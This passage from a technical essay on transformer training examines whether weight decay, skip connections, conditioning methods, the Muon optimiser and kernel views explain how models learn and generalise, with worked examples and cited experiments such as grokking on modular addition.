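To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied weight decay separately in attention and in the feed-forward blocks. Stronger decay in attention lowered the rank of both the query–key and value–output products. They found the same in an image model. The effect on perplexity was small:

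| Weight decay in attention | 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, feed-forward decay 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| Perplexity, feed-forward decay 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

The best setting of weight decay in attention improved perplexity by at most 1% over no decay, and the strongest setting was slightly worse than the best. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.04, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Raising decay in the feed-forward blocks from 0 to 0.25 had a larger effect, lowering perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52 with attention's decay at 0.1. The theorem doesn't apply to the feed-forward blocks, because a non-linear function separates their two matrices. Low rank in attention therefore can't explain most of the benefit of weight decay in this experiment.

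The weights of Llama 2 7B, a released model, show signs of the same effect. In nearly every head, the sum of the product's singular values almost equals the penalty on its factors, as expected once the two quantities have converged. The theorem applies exactly to the value–output product but not to the query–key product, which has a rotary encoding between its factors. Weight decay may therefore contribute to the low stable rank that *Q-First* measured in trained query matrices, although that model still needed its small singular values.

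### Are the extra parameters needed after training?

A model may need many parameters to learn a function that a smaller network could compute. Pruning, which deletes parameters from a trained network, tests this. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that small image classifiers contained subnetworks, often with less than a fifth of the weights, that could reach the full network's accuracy when trained alone. But the subnetworks had to start from the same initial values they had in the full network. With new random values, they learned more slowly and did worse. The final function evidently fit into far fewer parameters, and the extra ones had helped by supplying more starting points.

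In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed half the weights of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, with almost no increase in perplexity. But OPT-175B was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,900 for Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained on more text per parameter may have fewer weights they can lose without harm. The effect also depends on which part of the model is reduced. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a study in which lowering the rank of feed-forward matrices after training improved reasoning, while doing the same to attention matrices mostly hurt performance.

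Experiments with small models give clearer evidence that spare capacity speeds up learning. Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest model that could memorise a set of facts, and training slowed dramatically as they approached it. Song and Ye found that the number of passes through a random dataset needed to memorise it was roughly

$$12\,e^{11.1f}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset fills. This gives about 3,100 passes for a dataset that fills half the capacity, but only 37 for one that fills a tenth. They fitted the formula to their measurements rather than deriving it, so it may not hold for large language models.

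Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorise data. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on one set of random strings and then replaced it with another. The models learned the second set faster, although the first set contained nothing that could help predict the second. Their largest one-layer model memorised some new strings after seeing them once. The models had apparently learned a reusable way of storing strings.

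How many parameters a trained language model needs seems to depend on the task. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash knows less than V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many parameters, but performs comparably on reasoning tasks if it can generate more intermediate text. This fits the idea that models need parameters to store facts, but that extra computation can partly replace parameters in reasoning. DeepSeek trained both models on almost the same amount of text, so data quantity is unlikely to explain the difference in knowledge.

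### What happens to a lookup table that runs out of room

A model's capacity limits the size of any lookup table it could contain, and the feed-forward blocks appear to store most of that table. Nguyen and colleagues took a model that had forgotten its first set of strings and restored its old feed-forward weights while keeping the new attention weights. The model again predicted the first set better than chance. A simple classifier could also usually identify which string the model was reading from attention's output, even when the string was new. These results suggest that attention supplies a search term and the feed-forward block stores the answer. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, small add-ons stored about 1.5 times as much per parameter in the feed-forward blocks as in attention.

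Morris and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of web text and found double descent again. Loss on new text was worst when the information in the training set roughly matched the model's capacity, and it fell quickly as the training set grew beyond that point. They suggest that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, which leads to generalisation. With enough deduplicated text, the models completed training passages word for word no more often than unseen ones. The remaining exact completions were therefore due to generalisation, which a table of stored passages can't explain.

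But a full memory is neither sufficient nor necessary for learning a general rule. Random strings have no rule to learn, and Nguyen and colleagues' models memorised the most common strings and left out the rest. A language model could similarly save space by memorising frequent phrases and ignoring rare ones.

Song and Ye trained transformers on half of all the division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and tested them on the other half. Some small models solved the new problems as soon as they had learned the training problems, even though they had enough capacity to memorise them. Larger models often memorised first and generalised much later, a delay known as grokking. This delay first appeared at roughly the model size where memorising an equally large random dataset became as fast as learning the rule. This suggests that the outcome depends on which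 solution gradient descent reaches first, as well as on the model's capacity.

Training settings can also determine whether a model uses the regularities in its data. Basareh and colleagues built some datasets in which every relation was symmetric, so half the facts followed from the other half. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, these datasets needed models as large as those needed for random facts, but smaller models were enough once they also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule.

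## Do design choices work because they keep matrices well-conditioned?

A network can be capable of representing a good solution but fail to reach it in training because gradient descent moves too slowly in some directions. According to the conditioning account, normalisation, skip connections and carefully chosen starting weights help mainly by preventing this. The account relies on the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest.

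### What a large condition number costs

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(x^2+100y^2)$, which has curvature 1 along $x$ and 100 along $y$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta$ and $y$ by $1-100\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.02, $y$ grows in magnitude with every step. The best step size, $\eta=2/101$, shrinks the magnitudes of both by only about 2% a step, so reducing the distance to the minimum to a thousandth of its starting value takes about 345 steps. With curvatures of 1 and 4 it would take 14, and with equal curvatures a single step would reach the minimum.

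In a network, the curvature depends on the parameter Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the outputs change roughly linearly with small changes in the parameters and the loss is squared error, the curvatures are the squares of the Jacobian's singular values. A condition number of 10 therefore makes the largest curvature 100 times the smallest, as in the example. With a condition number of 1,000, the ratio is a million, and the same improvement would take about 3.5 million steps.

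Real training is usually less sensitive than this. A small singular value slows training only if the parameters have to move in the corresponding direction. For example, rotating a head's query and key matrices together doesn't change the attention scores, so the Jacobian has singular values of zero in those directions, but these don't slow training. The AdamW optimiser also adapts the step size for each parameter separately. This would solve the problem in the earlier example, but it helps much less when the steep and flat directions are mixtures of many parameters.

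### What the identity adds

The three-token averaging matrix from the earlier smoothing example has eigenvalues of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Because the matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues are positive, they are also its singular values, and its condition number is 10. A skip connection adds the identity matrix, which raises these values to 2, 1.5 and 1.1 and lowers the condition number to 1.8. Five such layers in a row have a condition number of 100,000 without skip connections and about 20 with them.

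Adding the identity doesn't always improve conditioning. If a block's matrix has an eigenvalue of −1, the sum has an eigenvalue of 0. Adding the identity helps reliably when the block's contribution is small. Gradients for early layers pass through each later layer's input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. If a block's own input Jacobian has no singular value above 0.1, adding a skip connection puts all the singular values between 0.9 and 1.1.

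The skip connection also has to be the identity or very close to it. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reproduces an argument for this that applies to designs like Llama's, which normalise only the input to each block. If every skip connection multiplies its input by $\lambda$, the direct path through $L$ blocks multiplies it by $\lambda^L$. Llama 3.1 8B has 64 skip connections, so $\lambda=0.9$ would shrink the signal to about a thousandth and $\lambda=1.1$ would enlarge it 446 times. Rescaling the blocks' outputs can't correct this, because the direct path bypasses the blocks. Giorlandino and Goldt's theory implies that deep models should have stronger skip connections, and shrinking the blocks' outputs is a safer way to achieve this than raising $\lambda$ above 1.

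Some proofs and experiments support the conditioning effect in simpler networks. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that in linear networks, skip connections shift the spectrum of each weight matrix upwards. This lowers an upper bound on the condition number of the curvature if the weights start close to zero. *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation* (2022) tested the idea on image networks. Adding skip connections raised the singular values of the layers' input Jacobians during the first ten steps of training, and the networks then learned faster. In image networks whose skip connections contain a learned matrix, adding the identity to that matrix also sped up training, as the theory predicted.

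### Attention needs its skip connection most

Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Always Skip Attention*, argue that attention is the worst-conditioned part of a transformer. If we leave out the softmax, a head computes

$$XW_QW_K^TX^TXW_V$$

where $X$ has the token vectors as its rows. (The weight matrices here are the transposes of those used earlier.) Since $X$ appears three times, the condition number of the output can grow as the cube of that of $X$. A feed-forward block without its non-linear function contains $X$ only once.

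They measured this in a small image transformer. The condition number of attention's output was around a thousand with the skip connection and approached a million without it. For the feed-forward block, it was around a thousand with or without the skip connection. They then trained the model from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, with one kind of skip connection removed. Removing those around the feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by about 2%, and removing those around attention lowered it by about 22%. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the model without skip connections around attention learned slowly and diverged after 30 epochs (passes through the data). In ConvMixer, a similar network that mixes image patches by convolution instead of attention, removing the skip connections changed accuracy by less than 0.2%.

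This pattern fits the theory well, but Ji and colleagues assume without proof that the worst-conditioned block limits the conditioning of the whole network, and that the condition number of a block's output can stand in for that of its Jacobian. Their proof that skip connections help also assumes that the matrix multiplying $X$ has no negative eigenvalues, which trained value and output matrices can violate.

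The failure could also come from lost information. In the rank collapse that Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas described, all tokens in the output become identical. Such an output has rank 1 and an infinite condition number, so it is an extreme case of bad conditioning, but a better optimiser can't recover the lost differences between tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether the failure came from slow learning or lost information.

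### Training without skip connections

If skip connections matter only for trainability, a model should be able to do without them once something else improves its conditioning. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) made a first attempt at this with language models. On WikiText-103, a deep transformer without skip connections stopped improving at a training loss of about 7.5 (a perplexity of about 1,800), even with normalisation. It became trainable when the researchers modified attention so that each token at first gave most of its weight to itself. Ji and colleagues note that this model needed about five times as many training steps as a standard one.

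*Cutting the Skip*, by Ji and coauthors, found starting values that make the input Jacobian of a block well-conditioned without skip connections or changes to the architecture. Image transformers trained this way did better than ordinary ones at tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image. The researchers suspect that skip connections have a drawback, because they keep bringing early features back into the deeper layers. Very deep models without skip connections are still hard to train, according to *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026). Its training method requires orthogonal starting matrices and attention scores whose scale depends on depth.

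Zhang and Martens (2026), in *Orthogonal Self-Attention*, changed attention itself. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects without stretching, so its singular values are all 1, and so is its condition number. To get one, they subtract each score from the score in the opposite direction, which gives a matrix $S$ with $S^T=-S$, and use $\exp(S)$ as the attention matrix. For two tokens with values $v_1$ and $v_2$, and a score difference of $s$, the outputs are

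$$v_1\cos s+v_2\sin s,\qquad -v_1\sin s+v_2\cos s$$

One weight is generally negative, so this isn't a kernel smoother. Repeating it any number of times doesn't make the tokens alike.

Zhang and Martens removed both the skip connections and the normalisation from an image transformer. With orthogonal attention, it matched the standard model on new data and learned almost as fast, while an otherwise standard model without skip connections did worse. The only dataset was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that current models classify very easily. Their starting values also make $S$ nearly zero, so the attention matrix begins close to the identity and each token at first receives little except its own value, much as it would through a skip connection.

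Language models can't use this design unchanged because their causal mask makes the attention matrix triangular, and an orthogonal triangular matrix must be diagonal. Each token could then only keep its own value or reverse its sign.

### Adding ten times the identity

Another line of work keeps the skip connections and tries to improve attention's conditioning further. Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance*, study the parameter Jacobian $J$ of one head with respect to its query, key and value matrices. Writing $\kappa$ for the condition number, $A$ for the attention weights and $\Lambda$ for the derivative of the softmax, their theorem states that

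$$\kappa(J)\le\kappa(X)^3\,\kappa(\Lambda)\,\kappa(W_V)\big(\kappa(W_Q)+\kappa(W_K)\big)+\kappa(X)\,\kappa(A)$$

The cube arises because a change in the query matrix affects the output through the querying token, the tokens it is compared with, and the values it receives, each of which contributes a factor of $X$.

The theorem is a reason to lower the condition numbers of the three weight matrices. One way is to add each matrix's largest singular value to all of its singular values. Singular values of 3 and 0.01 become 6 and 3.01, so the condition number falls from 300 to just under 2. This requires decomposing each matrix, which lengthened the training of one image model from 29 to 42 hours. A faster method adds a fixed matrix, with 10 on its main diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to each of the three weight matrices throughout training. This takes almost no extra compute.

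Saratchandran and Lucey have published related methods that act on other parts of attention:

- *Enhancing Transformers Through Conditioned Embedded Tokens* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2025) corrects the token vectors that enter the first layer, to bring the condition number of $X$ down to at most 2. In that paper they warned that altering the singular values of queries, keys or values could disrupt how attention relates tokens to one another, which is a risk their later method takes.
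- *Preconditioned Attention* (Saratchandran, 2026) divides each head's output for each token by its length.
- *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) changes only the starting values. The value matrix starts as a rectangular identity, and the query and key matrices start with all their singular values equal to 1.

The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that two models classified correctly, without and with each method. ViT-B is a standard image transformer, and Swin-B restricts attention to small windows of the image.

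| Method | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned token vectors | 80.3 → 81.3 | 83.1 → 83.9 |
| Ten times the identity | 80.7 → 81.7 | 83.4 → 84.1 |
| Preconditioned attention | 80.2 → 81.4 | 83.4 → 84.5 |
| Conditioned starting values | 80.3 → 81.5 | 83.4 → 84.6 |

The improvements are small but consistent. The gains from adding ten times the identity are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.4 for ViT-B, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Models with preconditioned attention or the conditioned starting values also reached the standard models' final accuracy in 20% to 30% fewer epochs, as one would expect from better conditioning.

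In a BERT model with 110 million parameters, adding ten times the identity matrix raised the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 78.6 to 79.4. More than 40% of that gain came from one of the eight tests, which measures how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical.

### Does better conditioning cause the improvement?

The theorem can't settle this question because it gives only an upper bound on the condition number, and lowering that bound doesn't guarantee better conditioning. Saratchandran and Lucey acknowledge this, and add that they have no proof that their method speeds up convergence.

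A more basic problem is that the bound is always infinite under the paper's own definition of $\kappa$, whatever the weight matrices are. Adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, so $\Lambda$ always has a singular value of zero, which makes $\kappa(\Lambda)$ infinite. Using the smallest nonzero singular value instead would keep the bound finite, but the proof needs the condition number of a product to be at most the product of the condition numbers, and that can fail under the new definition. For example, projections onto two planes that meet at 89 degrees would each have a condition number of 1, but their product would have one of about 57.

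The theorem behind the method that needs less computation is also false as stated. Its proof replaces a largest singular value with a smallest one. A diagonal matrix with entries −10 and 1 meets the theorem's conditions and has a condition number of 10, but adding ten times the identity changes the entries to 0 and 11, which makes the condition number infinite. The method is safe if the weights are small. When no singular value exceeds 1, adding ten times the identity brings the condition number to at most $11/9$, or about 1.2.

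These errors don't affect the measurements. In three trained models, the average condition number of attention's parameter Jacobian was lower with the method than without it. But the method also made other changes, at least one of them large.

Consider a head of size 64. Adding ten times the identity to the query and key matrices adds a fixed slice $\bar z$ of the token's normalised vector, multiplied by 10, to both the query and the key. The score gains a term

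$$\frac{100\;\bar z_i\cdot\bar z_j}{\sqrt{64}}$$

If the entries have variance 1, this is about 800 for a token compared with itself. For two unrelated tokens it averages zero, with a standard deviation of 100. Even a token whose slice has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.99 scores 8 lower, so it gets about 1/3,000 as much weight. Each token therefore attends almost entirely to itself when training begins, which in kernel smoothing terms means the bandwidth is extremely narrow. Since the value matrix also contains ten times the identity, the head passes on a magnified copy of part of the token's own vector, much like an extra skip connection.

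Training can move away from this starting point. The gradient with respect to $W$ is the same as the gradient with respect to $W+10I$, so the method is equivalent to ordinary attention with different starting values, except that weight decay pulls $W+10I$ towards $10I$ instead of zero. A control experiment could separate the effect of conditioning from that of the changed kernel by adding a diagonal matrix with entries of 10 and 0.1, which would still make tokens attend to themselves but would be badly conditioned. If accuracy rose just as much, conditioning would not be the reason.

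Varying the size of the addition gives a weaker test. With twice the identity, ViT-B scored 80.8, barely above the standard 80.7. The score rose to 81.7 with 10 or 12 times the identity and fell to 81.5 with 16 times. For small weights, conditioning keeps improving as the addition grows, so something else must limit the benefit. The size of the weights is a plausible candidate, because multiplying a matrix by 10 leaves its condition number unchanged but can destabilise training. When Saratchandran and Lucey removed layer normalisation and kept their addition, Swin-B's score fell to 80.5, well below the standard model's, so good conditioning of the weights evidently can't replace control over their size.

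### The other methods have rivals too

Conditioned starting values avoid some of these problems. The query and key matrices start in unrelated random directions, so tokens have no special tendency to attend to themselves. The improvement is still just as large, which suggests that it doesn't require that tendency.

However, ordinary starting values are not badly conditioned. A random matrix the size of one head's query matrix has a condition number of about 1.8 in BERT, where the matrix is 64 by 768, and about 1.4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Lowering the condition numbers of all three matrices from 1.8 to 1 reduces their contribution to the bound by a factor of about three, while the cube of $\kappa(X)$ is a billion if $\kappa(X)$ is a thousand. The new matrices also have larger singular values, all equal to 1, compared with about 0.4 to 0.7 for BERT's usual starting values.

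Mimetic initialisation, another method of choosing starting values, copies patterns found in trained models. On a small dataset of pet photographs, it raised accuracy from 26.7% to 47.7%, and conditioned starting values also reached 47.7%. On ImageNet, mimetic initialisation improved ViT-B by only 0.2 points. So good starting values can matter a lot when data are scarce, but a method can provide them without aiming at conditioning.

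Saratchandran and Lucey also tested larger language models. In a GPT-2 model with 472 million parameters, conditioned starting values lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 44.2 to 42.7. The baseline is weak, since Tsai and colleagues' standard model reached 24.1 on the same dataset. Differences in how the models split text could account for part of the gap. A model with 1.72 billion parameters overfitted its small training sets with every choice of starting values. Conditioning lowered its perplexity on TinyStories from 4.15 to 4.03, but the smaller model had reached 2.20.

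Preconditioned attention has the best support at a larger scale, although the evidence comes from a test of normalisation. The method divides a head's output by its length, which is normalisation without the learned gain and with no gradient passing through the division. Qiu and colleagues normalised each head separately in a language model with 15 billion parameters and got about two thirds of the benefit of their best gate. They attributed this to non-linearity, but a lower condition number could also explain it, because giving every row of a matrix the same length removes one source of uneven singular values.

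A result by Karbevski and Mijoski can also be read in two ways. They fixed the query matrix to the identity, which has a condition number of 1, and their models matched the standard model with fewer parameters. They attribute this to redundancy between the matrices. Their models also benefited from higher learning rates, and they suggest this is because each score then depends on one learned matrix instead of a product of two. That explanation is about ease of training, but it doesn't depend on the condition number.

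### Muon changes the update and leaves the model alone

An optimiser can be a cleaner test than a new layer design, because two optimisers can train exactly the same architecture. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. For each weight matrix, it keeps a running average of recent gradients, $G=USV^T$, and replaces it with

$$UV^T$$

Muon makes all the singular values of its update equal, so it moves equally far in two directions even if the gradient is 100 times as strong in one as in the other.

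Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a short polynomial that pushes the singular values towards 1. Zhang and Martens use a simpler polynomial in one version of orthogonal attention. Each step turns a singular value $s$ into $\tfrac12s(3-s^2)$, so four steps take 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the training computation. It then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter language model. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found a smaller benefit in a 2025 comparison that tuned every optimiser carefully. Muon and similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

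So uneven updates seem to slow the training of language models, though it is unclear by how much. This evidence supports the general idea behind the conditioning account better than the image transformer experiments do. It doesn't confirm any particular claim about layers, because Muon equalises the singular values of the update, not those of the Jacobian. Muon also doesn't remove the need to control size. Moonshot's engineers found that attention scores could grow very large under Muon, and they had to shrink the query and key matrices whenever that happened.

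### Hyper-connections and the size of the signal

DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections test the role of skip connections at scale. ByteDance researchers proposed the original hyper-connections in 2024. These give each token several parallel vectors, usually four, instead of one. A small learned matrix mixes the vectors at every block, so the skip connection is no longer the identity.

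This improves performance but brings back the problem of products over many layers. In a DeepSeek model with 27 billion parameters, the combined mixing matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of about 3,000, and training became unstable. DeepSeek therefore required each mixing matrix to have no negative entries, and rows and columns that each add up to 1. Such a matrix can't lengthen a signal, and neither can a product of such matrices. The amplification factor fell to about 1.6, which is above the theoretical limit of 1 because the program enforces the constraint only approximately.

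On the BBH reasoning problems, the ordinary model scored 43.8, the one with unconstrained hyper-connections 48.9 and the one with constrained hyper-connections 51.0. Most of the improvement thus came from having several parallel vectors. The constraint added another 2.1 points and made training stable. DeepSeek later used both constrained hyper-connections and Muon in its V4 models.

The constraint limits the largest singular value, but it doesn't keep the condition number low. With two parallel vectors, a permitted mixing matrix is

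$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 1 and 0.8. After 64 such steps they are 1 and about 0.0000006, so the condition number of the product is over a million. The average of the two vectors passes through unchanged, while the difference between them shrinks almost to zero unless the blocks renew it. DeepSeek's result is therefore good evidence that a network needs some path on which signals neither explode nor vanish, but it does little to show that all singular values have to be similar.

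### A lookup table has a condition number too

The loss in the first example, with curvatures of 1 and 100, also describes the training of a small lookup table. Suppose a matrix $W$ has to store two facts, with keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ of length 1 at right angles, and the second fact occurs 100 times as often as the first. The squared error, weighted by how often each fact occurs, is

$$\tfrac12\|Wk_1-v_1\|^2+\tfrac{100}{2}\|Wk_2-v_2\|^2$$

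The common fact forces gradient descent to take small steps, so it learns the rare one slowly. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal and equal in length, the gradient from a matrix that is still empty has two nonzero singular values in the same ratio, and Muon would make them equal. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Shuche Wang and colleagues studied this effect and found that Muon learned rare items better than Adam, and that most of its advantage came from using it on the value, output and feed-forward matrices.

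Similar keys cause the same difficulty even when both facts are equally common. If the keys have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the curvatures are 1.98 and 0.02, a ratio of 99. Training quickly fits what the two facts have in common but takes hundreds of steps to fit the difference.

Good conditioning would therefore help a transformer whether it was memorising a literal table or learning a general rule. This fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, whose gates lowered the condition number and sped up training without narrowing the gap between training loss and loss on new data. A layer's training speed is weak evidence of whether it ends up retrieving stored answers or computing new ones.

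## Do transformers only interpolate between training examples?

A model interpolates if it predicts a new case from the case's similarity to training examples. If transformers can do nothing else, they should fail whenever the most similar examples have answers that are wrong for the new case. The argument for this limit often relies on kernels, but they are different from the kernels in attention, which averages over the tokens of the current text. An interpolating model would in effect average over its training examples. Those examples are no longer available when the model runs, so they can influence its predictions only through its parameters.

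The two kinds of averaging are easiest to confuse when a prompt contains solved examples. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions about the training text, the ideal answer to such a prompt approaches a similarity-weighted average of the examples' answers. When they put a language model's own attention weights into this formula, it reproduced the model's output with over 80% accuracy. The formula averages over the prompt, so it doesn't explain how training produced a useful measure of similarity. It also can't explain why the order of the examples affects a model's answers, since a kernel average ignores order.

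### Every trained model as a kernel machine

A kernel machine stores training examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and predicts

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b$$

The coefficients $a_i$ can be negative and needn't add up to 1, unlike the weights of a kernel smoother. Domingos (2020) proved in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that gradient descent with very small steps always produces a model of roughly this form.

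The proof takes only a few steps. Let $L_i'$ be the rate at which the loss rises with the prediction for example $i$. A gradient step of size $\epsilon$ changes the parameters by $-\epsilon\sum_iL_i'\,\nabla f(x_i)$. This changes the prediction for any other input $x$ by about

$$-\epsilon\sum_iL_i'\;\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x_i)$$

The dot product of the two gradients is the neural tangent kernel from the analysis of gates. Adding up all the steps gives

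$$f_{\text{end}}(x)=f_{\text{start}}(x)-\sum_i\int L_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

where $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. Domingos calls the integral of $K_t$ alone the path kernel, and obtains the coefficients $a_i$ by dividing by it. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) later derived a version that is exact for steps of ordinary size.

Domingos concluded from this that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and that the network predicts by comparing a new input with all of them at once. If he is right, the theorem would cast doubt on the common belief that deep learning works by discovering new representations. It would also explain why networks often fail on inputs far from anything in their training data.

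But the formula differs from an ordinary kernel machine in two ways that weaken these conclusions. An ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient per example, but here, as Domingos acknowledges, the coefficients depend on the input $x$. The kernel also depends on the whole course of training, and therefore on the data. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, point out that if the kernel may depend on the data, every learning method is a kernel method. If a trained model computes a function $\Psi$, we can define $K(x,x')=\Psi(x)\Psi(x')$ and give one training example $x_1$, with $\Psi(x_1)\neq0$, the coefficient $1/\Psi(x_1)$. The kernel machine's output is then exactly $\Psi(x)$, even if $\Psi$ does arithmetic without error.

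The path kernel is more informative than this artificial one because it shows which examples pushed a prediction up or down. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) found that it helped explain what small networks did on simple tasks. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, their network couldn't extrapolate to shapes too different from the training set, as Domingos would expect. But the theorem holds for every model trained this way, including any that has learned an exact rule, so it can't show that transformers only interpolate.

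### A kernel that changes during training

The interpolation claim is literally true in one case. Jacot and colleagues, who introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), proved that it stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide and starts from suitably scaled random parameters. Such a network predicts by similarity to its training examples, using a measure of similarity that its architecture and starting parameters fix before it sees any data. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning" because nothing that happens inside such a network during training affects the result.

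In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes. A model with three parameters is enough to show how:

$$f(x)=v\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$$

Its tangent kernel is $(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')+v^2\,x\cdot x'$. Suppose training starts at $v=3$ and $w=(0,0)$, the correct answer is $20x_1$, and the two features are uncorrelated. Gradient descent with small steps ends at $v=5$ and $w=(4,0)$. This changes the kernel from $9x_1x_1'+9x_2x_2'$ to $41x_1x_1'+25x_2x_2'$. Both features count equally towards similarity at first, but by the end the relevant one, $x_1$, counts 1.64 times as much as $x_2$.

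In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured this effect in image classifiers. They trained a network normally at first, then froze its tangent kernel and used that kernel for the rest of training. A kernel frozen after three or four epochs outperformed the initial one by a factor of three, and one frozen after 15% to 45% of the training time did as well as full training. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) likewise found that a kernel machine using the final tangent kernel had essentially the same error on new data as the network.

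These results partly support both sides. Networks do much better than methods that use a fixed measure of similarity, so learning features matters. What counts as a feature is disputed, however, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues for a definition under which even fixed-kernel networks learn some. But a method that compares new inputs with training examples can replace the trained network if it uses the network's measure of similarity. Whether transformers "only interpolate" therefore depends on how similarity is measured. The claim can be tested if similarity is measured on the raw inputs, but it rules out very little if any learned measure is allowed.

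### Learning to add on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that went from memorising examples to computing a rule. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

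The researchers then worked out how the trained model adds. It places each number on several circles, at angle $2\pi ka/113$ on circle $k$. Attention and the feed-forward block multiply sines and cosines to get the angle for $a+b$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$. Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score of about

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\Big)$$

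Every cosine is largest at the right answer. With one circle, the best wrong answer would score 99.8% as high as the right one. But the model uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and a wrong answer that scores high on one scores low on others.

Interventions confirmed this description. Removing the five frequencies reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also found that the circles had been forming gradually long before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The jump came when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the model did not generalise.

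A fixed kernel has great difficulty with this task. An untrained network treats the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so 4 is no closer to 5 than to 90. In a wide two-layer network with separate inputs for $a$ and $b$, two sums are similar only if they share a number in the same position. Changing only the other number always changes the answer, so the nearest examples always have a different answer. The examples most similar to 4 + 4, for instance, are sums such as 4 + 9 and 20 + 4, while other sums that equal 8, such as 3 + 5, share neither number with it.

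Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a fixed kernel which treats all numbers alike can't do well unless it trains on some constant fraction of all possible sums, however large the modulus. A network that fits its training data without any large weights needs a fraction that shrinks as the modulus grows. In their experiments with two-layer networks, the tangent kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. They report that simple transformers also leave the fixed-kernel regime only after overfitting. Making the starting weights smaller could remove the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) adds that infinitely wide networks with a fixed kernel don't show this delay on such tasks.

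*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) examines how the kernel changes as a small network learns to compute $a+b$ modulo 29. At the start of training, the kernel's strongest patterns varied with $a$ alone or $b$ alone. Patterns that vary with $a+b$ emerged during training, fastest around when accuracy on unseen sums began to rise. By the end, their overlap with the waves the network uses to add was about 95% of the maximum. Two sums with the same answer, such as 4 + 4 and 3 + 5, had thus become similar under the kernel.

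The circles were not in the input, so finding them is most of what the network has to learn. Someone who believes that networks only interpolate could still say that the network interpolates on the circles once it has found them, because the score for $c$ falls smoothly as $c$ moves away from the correct angle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings lead to different circuits for the same task.

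### A rule with one entry missing

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) describes a test that a model can't pass by relying on similarity between the given inputs. The test uses a cellular automaton, a ring of 101 cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every time step, each cell's new value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits. Gray chose one pattern and, wherever it occurred, left the resulting cell out of the training loss, so the model saw the pattern as input but never received the correct output for it.

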